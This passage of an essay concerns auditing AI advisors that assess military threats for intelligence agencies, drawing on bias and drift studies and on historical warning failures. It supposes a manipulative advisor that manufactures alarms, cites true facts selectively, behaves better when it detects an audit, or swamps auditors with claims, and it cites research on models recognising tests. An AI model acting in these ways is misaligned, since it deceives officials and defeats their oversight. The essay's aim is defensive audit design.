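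*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) may be the closest published example of a repeated test. Five chatbot set-ups scored the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. On the main scale, from −5 to +5, two runs of one set-up on the same day typically differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points. Runs on consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day.

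After that, the scores drifted slowly, except where a company had changed its service. Vasilyev identified three such changes, which shifted the judgments with little or no sign of this in the chat window. The chatbots could search the web, so their evidence could have changed between tests. They were also judging how policies affect the United States rather than foreign threats.

A record of the model's name may not reveal such a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model whose answers changed between June and August under the same identifier, although its developer says it never updates the weights behind an identifier. One measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. An agency could check for such changes by running a few old files through the model every week and scoring each kind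 of threat separately.

Test results can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice, and when it reasoned first, its answers looked normal until 90 percent of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An auditor should therefore test the advisor at the settings the agency uses and again with reasoning off.

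### When threats become rare

An assessor's idea of a threat can widen without anyone intending it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 students a series of 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. After the first 200, they made threatening faces rarer for some of the students. Those students began to see threats in the kinds of faces they had earlier judged harmless, while students who saw the same mix throughout did not.

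In similar experiments with coloured dots, people counted more shades as blue when blue dots became rarer. This happened even when Levari and colleagues warned participants about the change, told them to be consistent, and offered money to the most consistent. When blue dots became more common, people counted fewer shades as blue. If threat assessment works the same way, assessors will tend to overstate the danger in quiet years and understate it in a crisis.

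Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that other tasks produce the opposite effect, with people searching a scene for a target usually missing it more often when targets are rare. It is also unclear whether language models behave like students looking at faces. But if developers tune an AI advisor on the ratings of analysts whose idea of threat has widened, the advisor could pick up that wider idea.

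An advisor that reads its recent reports before writing the next one may judge each incident against the quiet months before it. An auditor who tested the advisor only on an old file would miss this effect. A better test is to insert an old incident into the current file and see whether the advisor gives it the same rating as before.

### Swapping the countries' names

If an advisor reads the same evidence with the countries' names exchanged, any change in its rating comes from the names. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven families of small open models this way. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two unnamed countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and inserted real countries' names. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably, then reversed the names and asked again. They also asked which had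 acted less justifiably, to check that the model was not just favouring one position in the list.

Most of the models were close to neutral before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to users. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country, though seven model families are too few to establish a general pattern. Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, went from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1. Instructing it to be neutral weakened this preference but did not remove it.

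Invented names did not solve the problem either, because Qwen's answers favored a fictional "Zhaodong" over a fictional "Bretherland". Plain labels such as "State A" might work better. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also starts from scenarios without named countries, so an auditor could use the unnamed version for comparison.

The effect of a swap can vary a lot between models. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in one set of results about disputes between Britain and China, GPT-4o-mini always took the same side under the original names. After the swap, its verdicts split almost evenly, while a larger Qwen model's verdicts hardly changed.

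These studies measured judgements of blame or choices of action, not estimates of danger. A threat assessor may also have good reasons to treat two countries differently. Suppose an advisor rates a border build-up at 70 when the country is a rival and 45 when it is an ally. If the rival has invaded a neighbour and the ally never has, some of the 25-point gap is reasonable. The auditor could add each country's record to the file, swap those records along with the names, and see how much of the gap remains. If the gap was 10 points last year with identical files, the advisor has changed.

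### Predictions and sources

The auditor can also ask the advisor to attach dated predictions to every serious warning. An advisor that warns of an attack might have to estimate the chance that the adversary will call up reservists within 30 days. The auditor can use the Brier score to grade many such forecasts, but even a few failed forecasts are some evidence about a particular alarm.

Suppose a predicted call-up follows 60 percent of warranted warnings and 30 percent of manufactured ones. A failed prediction is then 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the warning was manufactured as if it was warranted. Two failures are about 3 times as likely, if they are independent. Failed predictions are weak evidence of manufacture because an adversary can change its plans, sometimes because of the warning.

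Tracing the advisor's sources can produce stronger evidence. The auditor splits the assessment into claims and looks for the document behind each alarming one. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a similar procedure that splits a forecast's stated reasons into single claims and checks when the information behind each became available. In a threat assessment, the auditor would also check that the document exists and that the advisor has not strengthened its wording, for instance by changing "considering" to "preparing".

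The auditor should then find out how much the bad claims affected the warning. Suppose an assessment contains 12 alarming claims, of which 9 match their sources, 2 are stronger than their sources and 1 has no source. The auditor corrects the two overstated claims, removes the unsourced one, and asks the advisor to reassess the danger. If the alarm falls from 70 to 68, the mistakes made little difference to the warning. If it falls to 45, most of the 30-point rise depended on them.

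### What the model may already know

An old file is a poor test if the model's training data includes what happened next. A new version trained on accounts of the crisis ending peacefully may rate the old evidence as less dangerous, which could cancel out 15 points of new inflation and make the advisor look unchanged. If the crisis ended in war, the new version's ratings could look inflated when they aren't.

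Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on events from before their training data ended. Instructing them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 percent of that gap overall, and only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so an auditor reading it would have found little sign of the problem.

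Scoring an advisor's "predictions" of past events has the same weakness. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast* that each new model's training data comes closer to the present, so questions that tested foresight last year may only test memory now. Web access can also reveal how events turned out. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that searches restricted to pages from before a given date often returned later information, for example because someone had updated an old page. An auditor should therefore disconnect the advisor from the web during the test.

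The auditor could avoid the memory problem by reversing the test and giving today's file to last year's version, which can't have learned how today's crisis will end. The agency would have to keep the old version running, which may be impossible if an outside company hosts it. The old version would also lack a year of background knowledge, so the auditor would need to add a short history to the file.

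### Can the advisor tell that it is a test?

An advisor that recognises a test might behave more moderately than it does in normal use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that current models can tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance, and that the newest model in each commercial family they tested did this better than the older ones. They did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

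Published evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is limited. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises studies in which awareness of a test usually had little effect on what models did. Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, but could not rule out an effect. None of these studies tested threat assessments, and a misaligned advisor would have an obvious reason to behave well when it recognised an audit. An auditor can make the audit harder to recognise by mixing old material into routine work.

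### True facts, badly chosen

An advisor can mislead by citing mostly alarming facts, even if all of them are true. Suppose a file contains 40 hostile acts and 40 reassuring ones. Last year's version of the advisor cited 10 hostile acts and 9 reassuring ones from it, while today's version cites 14 hostile acts and 2 reassuring ones. Every citation is accurate, so source tracing finds nothing wrong. An auditor can notice the change only by comparing what each version left out.

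If an AI system chose the documents for the file, even this comparison may fail, and the auditor would again need a random sample of everything the agency collected.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent probability that an alarm is manufactured and, as before, needs a likelihood ratio of 45 to discount it. Three findings count against the advisor. All the percentages are invented:

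| Finding | Share of manufactured alarms | Share of warranted alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's version rates old files much higher | 64% | 8% | 8 |
| Two dated predictions fail | 49% | 16% | about 3 |
| The alarm has risen much more than outside indicators | 60% | 15% | 4 |

If the findings are independent, their combined ratio is 8 × 3 × 4 = 96, well above 45, and the probability that the alarm is manufactured rises to about 91 percent.

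But suppose the outside indicators are news counts, and the auditor concluded that the predictions had failed from the lack of newspaper reports of a reservist call-up. If the adversary kept journalists away from its bases, the predictions would seem to fail and the news counts would stay low even though the warning was right. One gap in the news could therefore explain both findings. Shared errors like this are also why ten indicators provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

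A cautious auditor would count only the stronger of the two. The total is then 8 × 4 = 32, and the probability of manufacture is about 78 percent. That falls short of the required ratio, so the auditor may not discount the alarm.

The auditor could still strengthen the case by checking the predictions against satellite images that the advisor did not select. If the images show no sign of a call-up, the failed predictions no longer depend on the news, and counting them separately would bring the total back to 96. At either total, an auditor with time for a full investigation should still carry one out first.

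### Why the world remains a separate question

Even a clear result from the old files would leave most of the alarm in the example unexplained. The change in the advisor accounts for 10 of the 30 points and the new evidence for the other 20, but the outside indicator rose by only 10. The adversary may be making secret preparations that the indicator missed, or someone may have planted false reports in the file.

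The fixed-evidence test can't distinguish these explanations, because both versions of the advisor would read a planted report the same way. Name-swapping has the same limit. Source tracing could expose the planted report, but only if the auditor can trace the claim beyond the file to whoever first made it.

These tests can show that an advisor has changed its standards, treats countries differently or makes claims without sources, but officials still need evidence about the adversary to judge how dangerous the world is. An advisor could pass all the tests and still miss a war because none of its sources knew about the decision to attack, or fail them in a year when war really was close.

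## How can an audit avoid suppressing a warranted warning?

If officials take an auditor's finding of real faults in an AI advisor as proof that the danger is imaginary, the audit can help an adversary achieve surprise. This risk grows during a long peace, because each time an auditor dismisses a warning and no attack follows, officials have one more reason to trust the auditor's doubts, even when a later warning is correct.

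### Why sceptics have good records

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Each year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. He said he was "only wrong twice". That is a success rate of about 96 percent, but his forecasts would have been useless in 1914 and 1939, when the world wars began.

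An auditor can build the same kind of record. Suppose 50 alarming assessments are reviewed over 20 years, and an attack follows only one of them. An auditor who calls all 50 inflated will seem right 98 percent of the time. A more careful auditor, who accepts the one real warning and 10 of the others, will seem right only 80 percent of the time. Officials who grade auditors by whether an attack came would promote the first auditor, who dismissed the real warning.

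Agencies could measure how often auditors wrongly reject sound warnings. They could disguise old warnings that were well supported, mix them with warnings that contain known fabrications, and count how many of the sound ones each auditor rejects, so that no auditor could pass by rejecting everything.

### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. According to Betts, the failure to foresee the war came largely from disregarding warning signs because they contradicted finished assessments that played down the danger.

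An earlier false alarm had made this worse. In May 1973 the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely than it did in October. When none came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Research on tornado warnings examines whether the public stops listening after false alarms, but in this case a single false alarm reduced the influence of the military's most senior officer.

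An audit for inflated warnings would probably have made things even worse. In May it might well have called the warning inflated, and after the quiet summer that judgment would have seemed correct. In October the official estimate rated war unlikely, so the auditor would have had no rise in alarm to examine. If Elazar had asked for a review of his worries, an auditor who used the official estimate as a baseline would have judged them inflated.

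An auditor should also look for understatement. Running the month-by-month CUSUM test in the other direction can flag an advisor whose alarm lags behind the outside indicators. In October 1973, this would have led an auditor to ask why the estimate was lower than in May while Egyptian and Syrian forces were massing.

After the war, the Israeli government appointed the Agranat Commission to investigate. Reformers wanted a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more independence for civilian intelligence, and a central unit to evaluate the evidence. The United States had, or had recently had, an equivalent of each, as Betts notes, but American intelligence also failed to foresee the war.

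### Israel before 7 October 2023

Fifty years later, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. Israel had learned of a plan for such an invasion as early as 2018, but its domestic security agency, Shin Bet, did not consider it a realistic threat, according to the agency's inquiry as reported by Michigan Public (2025). In May 2022, military intelligence obtained a detailed version of the plan, code-named "Jericho Wall".

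Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes testimony to a military review of how officers handled Hamas's attack plan. Most senior officers thought the plan showed the forces Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was about to launch. Only two or three fairly junior intelligence soldiers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes one of them, Sergeant "V", who wrote to senior officers shortly before the attack that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

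The result of an audit of V's warning would have depended on the method. The army's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack involved six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers. The attack in Jericho Wall was far bigger, so an auditor who compared the warning with the army's own expectations would have called it inflated. An auditor who traced the sources would have found a real document and real exercises, and should have passed the warning while noting that the evidence did not show whether Hamas had decided to attack or when it would.

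Even the second auditor could have reached the wrong conclusion with an incomplete file. Some senior officers who read the plan in the year before the war did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. An ambitious plan is harder to dismiss as a fantasy when the adversary has spent five years improving it.

Acting on the warning too early might also have discredited it. Israeli investigators now believe that Hamas came close to launching the attack at least twice before, in spring 2022 and spring 2023. If Israel had reinforced the border in April 2023 and Hamas had waited, officials would probably have recorded the warning as a false alarm.

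These findings are not final. In July 2026, Roni Numa, the retired general who heads the review, said his team was only beginning to understand what had happened, according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*.

### Does every remedy have a cost?

Betts, a political scientist, argues that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. He puts most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. He says the usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems.

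Betts gives the example of multiple advocacy, in which officials with rival views argue before the leader. Giving every side equal resources strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones, and a leader who is not an expert will struggle to choose between experts. Time is also a serious limit. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

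A CIA review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, gives another example. In 2005, a presidential commission proposed that agencies create more centres to combine their analysis. Betts objected that such centres would reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

His argument shows that failures will continue, but some procedures may still produce fewer than others. It also gives a reason to ask what new mistake any audit design would make likely.

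### When leaders want the warning to be wrong

An audit can also give leaders a respectable reason to reject an assessment they dislike, because they can say it failed a review instead of admitting they didn't want to hear it.

Two dismissals in 2025 show that it can be hard for outsiders to tell a correction from a punishment. In May, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard fired Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reports that her office said the two opposed President Donald Trump, without giving examples, and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. A week earlier, a Council memo had become public that found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the Tren de Aragua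 gang. The administration had cited such coordination to justify deporting Venezuelan immigrants. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence for the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had preliminarily assessed that American strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months, while Trump said they had obliterated it. According to Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025), the Pentagon gave no details of its reasons. Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025) relays a report that officials cited a "loss of confidence". Senator Mark Warner accused the administration of treating intelligence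 as a loyalty test. The timing fits the critics' account in both cases but doesn't prove a motive.

The Council's unwelcome assessment made a foreign threat look smaller than the administration had claimed, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's made one look larger. An audit that searches only for inflated threats would be useful to leaders mainly against assessments like the agency's.

A real audit followed in February 2026. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, successor to the panel that studied the Soviet war scare, reviewed hundreds of the agency's reports from the past decade and found that 19 fell short of professional standards and were not independent of politics. An internal review led by Michael Ellis agreed, and Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise the 19 reports. The agency released redacted versions of three. None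 of the three was about the risk of war, and one concerned contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026) quotes Senator Tom Cotton, who praised Ratcliffe for correcting the record after earlier administrations had mixed analysis with politics, and Warner, who said the board was no substitute for the CIA's own independent judgement. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a critic warns that analysts may learn from retractions which conclusions are acceptable. Officials have not named the other 16 reports, so outsiders can't check whether the audit was fair.

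A leader who can choose what to audit, and how often, can get a warranted warning flagged without corrupting the auditor. If each audit has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a warranted warning, and the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten audits will flag it. Agencies can guard against this by choosing assessments for audit at random or by a fixed rule, recording who asked for each audit, and reporting every clearance along with every flag.

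### Two weights for each explanation

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a remedy called comparative risk assessment in 1990, after criticising the overconfident 1984 estimates of the Soviet war scare. Analysts set out each major explanation of the evidence and weigh it by its rough probability and by the risk to the country if officials reject it and it turns out to be true.

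For 1984, the Board listed three explanations. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to stop the American arms build-up, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle and a weak economy, or sincerely afraid of an attack. The Board accepted that an analyst could reasonably have thought either of the first two most likely. But wrongly rejecting the third was much more dangerous than wrongly rejecting the others, and readers would not have learned that from the estimates.

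Suppose an AI advisor warns that a rival will seize a disputed island within a month. Satellite images show landing craft gathering, but the auditor finds that one of the advisor's key reports has no traceable source. All the numbers are invented:

| Explanation | Probability | Harm if officials wrongly reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival plans to seize the island | 15% | 100 (the attack surprises the garrison) |
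| The rival is bluffing to win a concession | 35% | 15 (officials mobilise against a bluff) |
| The rival is holding an exercise, and the advisor has inflated its importance | 50% | 20 (mobilising frightens a rival with no hostile plan) |

An auditor limited to a single verdict would probably call the alarm inflated. Officials who see both columns can tell that the least likely explanation is also the most dangerous one to reject. The Board did not ask analysts to multiply the two weights, but the products are 15, about 5 and 10, which ranks the attack first.

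The likelihood-ratio rule uses the same inputs but reduces them to a verdict before officials see them. The Board wanted policymakers to see the alternatives, and it thought analysts would provide them only if policymakers insisted.

The harm column is the weak point because a manipulative advisor could describe an attack so terrible that it counts heavily however unlikely it is. A 0.1 percent chance of a harm of 100,000 counts as much as a certain harm of 100. A careless version of the Board's method would amount to worst-case analysis, which Betts lists among his flawed remedies. Someone other than the advisor should therefore fill in both columns, and the table should always include the harm of acting on manufactured alarm.

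### Precautions while the doubt remains

Officials don't have to settle which explanation is right before they do anything. For the island, they might choose between doing nothing, mobilising, and taking quiet precautions, such as ordering more satellite images, restocking the garrison and moving its aircraft into shelters. Here are invented losses for each choice:

| Action | Attack (15%) | Bluff (35%) | Exercise (50%) | Average loss |
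|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 5 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Quiet precautions | 40 | 3 | 2 | 8.1 |
| Full mobilisation | 20 | 15 | 20 | 18.3 |

Quiet precautions are the best choice here across a wide range of probabilities. If the other two explanations stay in the same proportion to each other, precautions have the lowest average loss whenever the chance of an attack is between about 0.6 and 44 percent. Two auditors who put that chance at 5 and 30 percent would therefore recommend the same action to officials.

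Precautions carry their own risks. A rival may notice them and respond, so officials should prefer measures that would be useless for an attack. During Able Archer 83, the safest course was to leave readiness unchanged. Precautions can also expose a secret source, because a rival who sees them may work out how the other side learned of its plans. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* says that the wish to protect valuable sources helped keep the Israeli alert level low just before the 2023 attack.

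### How should the audit handle a doubtful warning?

An auditor who doubts a warning should pass it on with a note attached, so that officials can read both and ask questions. If the auditor wrongly withholds the warning, officials can't notice the mistake. For the island, the note might read: "Satellite images confirm the landing craft. We cannot trace the report of an attack order, and without it the advisor's alarm falls from 80 to 55. We expect an answer by Thursday." Officials may ignore such notes once they have seen hundreds of them, so the auditor should keep them short and leave most warnings unmarked.

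An audit needs a deadline because an attack could come before the audit is finished. In the weeks before the Hamas attack, the Israeli military set up teams to re-examine its assumptions about the group. The teams delivered some conclusions in late September 2023, and according to Ynet, more were due in November, after the attack. An agency could limit the audit to less time than the adversary would need to attack. If the auditor has not finished by then, the warning should stand and the precautions should continue. A manipulative advisor could exploit this rule by giving the auditor too many claims to check in time.

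Analysts who think the auditor is wrong also need a way to say so. Hanauer and Connell found that Israeli dissenters had no place in any formal process and that a rigid hierarchy stifled them, especially the women among the analysts and border observers. A channel that bypasses the chain of command would help, but it can fill up quickly. If 1,000 analysts each used it once a year, somebody would have to read about 19 messages a week. Only people should be able to use the channel, because the advisor could also flood it if it had access.

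Someone must also be required to respond to warnings. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recommends making a named official responsible for turning warnings into action, and reducing the political damage to those who act on a sound warning that proves false, damage that Elazar suffered in 1973. An agency could require the named official to answer each dissent in writing, with reasons, within a few days. The lieutenant colonel who dismissed V's warning as imaginary would then have had to explain what was wrong with the evidence.

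### Do red teams and devil's advocates help?

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to challenge its plans or beliefs, and a devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Investigators often recommend them after a surprise. Hanauer and Connell criticise Israel for making little use of such methods before 2023, and the Israeli military called for more scepticism and "constructive disagreement" in its own report, according to the BBC.

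The red teams that Israel set up in September 2023 were supposed to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, but they largely agreed with it. People from the same organisation who read the same reports may well share its assumptions.

A red team can also overstate a threat. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the CIA's evidence on Soviet forces and reached much more alarming conclusions, many of which later proved exaggerated. A devil's advocate, meanwhile, is easy to ignore because everyone knows they were assigned to disagree. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was wary of the whole approach and said that an estimate should not come from a "governmental debating society".

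Most of this evidence comes from failures, which makes it hard to interpret. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws on Betts's claim that accurate signals always exist before a major failure. Investigators will therefore nearly always find someone like V whom the leaders should have believed. They rarely count the analysts who were just as certain but wrong, so nobody knows how often listening to dissenters would have caused a false alarm.

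The red team in an audit for threat inflation should argue that the advisor's warning is right, because the auditor is already the sceptic. The team should see the evidence before it sees the auditor's conclusion, and it should include analysts who actually believe the warning. It also needs people who know the adversary well. Numa said he was shocked that some Israeli units had thought speech-to-text software could replace a listener who understood Arabic and the culture.

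### Can an audit protect anyone if it never blocks a warning?

People in laboratory games responded to a hawkish message even when they knew the sender's motives, so an auditor's note may not undo the fear a leader feels as soon as they read a manipulative advisor's warning. This gives some support to the objection that an audit which only adds notes is useless against such an advisor.

The protection has to come from limits on what officials may do. Before a first strike, for instance, they should need evidence that the advisor neither supplied nor selected. A manipulative advisor could still cause worry and expense, but could not start a war with a single report. Leaders might override this rule in a crisis, so the officers who would carry out the order should also know whether the independent evidence exists.

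The advisor could still wear the government down with small alarms. In the island example, once fewer than about 1 in 170 of its warnings precede a real attack, even quiet precautions cost more than they save. The agency would then have good reason to take the advisor out of service.

An audit need not suppress a warranted warning, because the agency can assess the warning separately from the advisor that gave it. Analysts who have not read the advisor's assessment could review the original evidence, including a random sample of what the advisor left out, and write their own assessment. This might take several days, and the precautions should stay in place until they finish.
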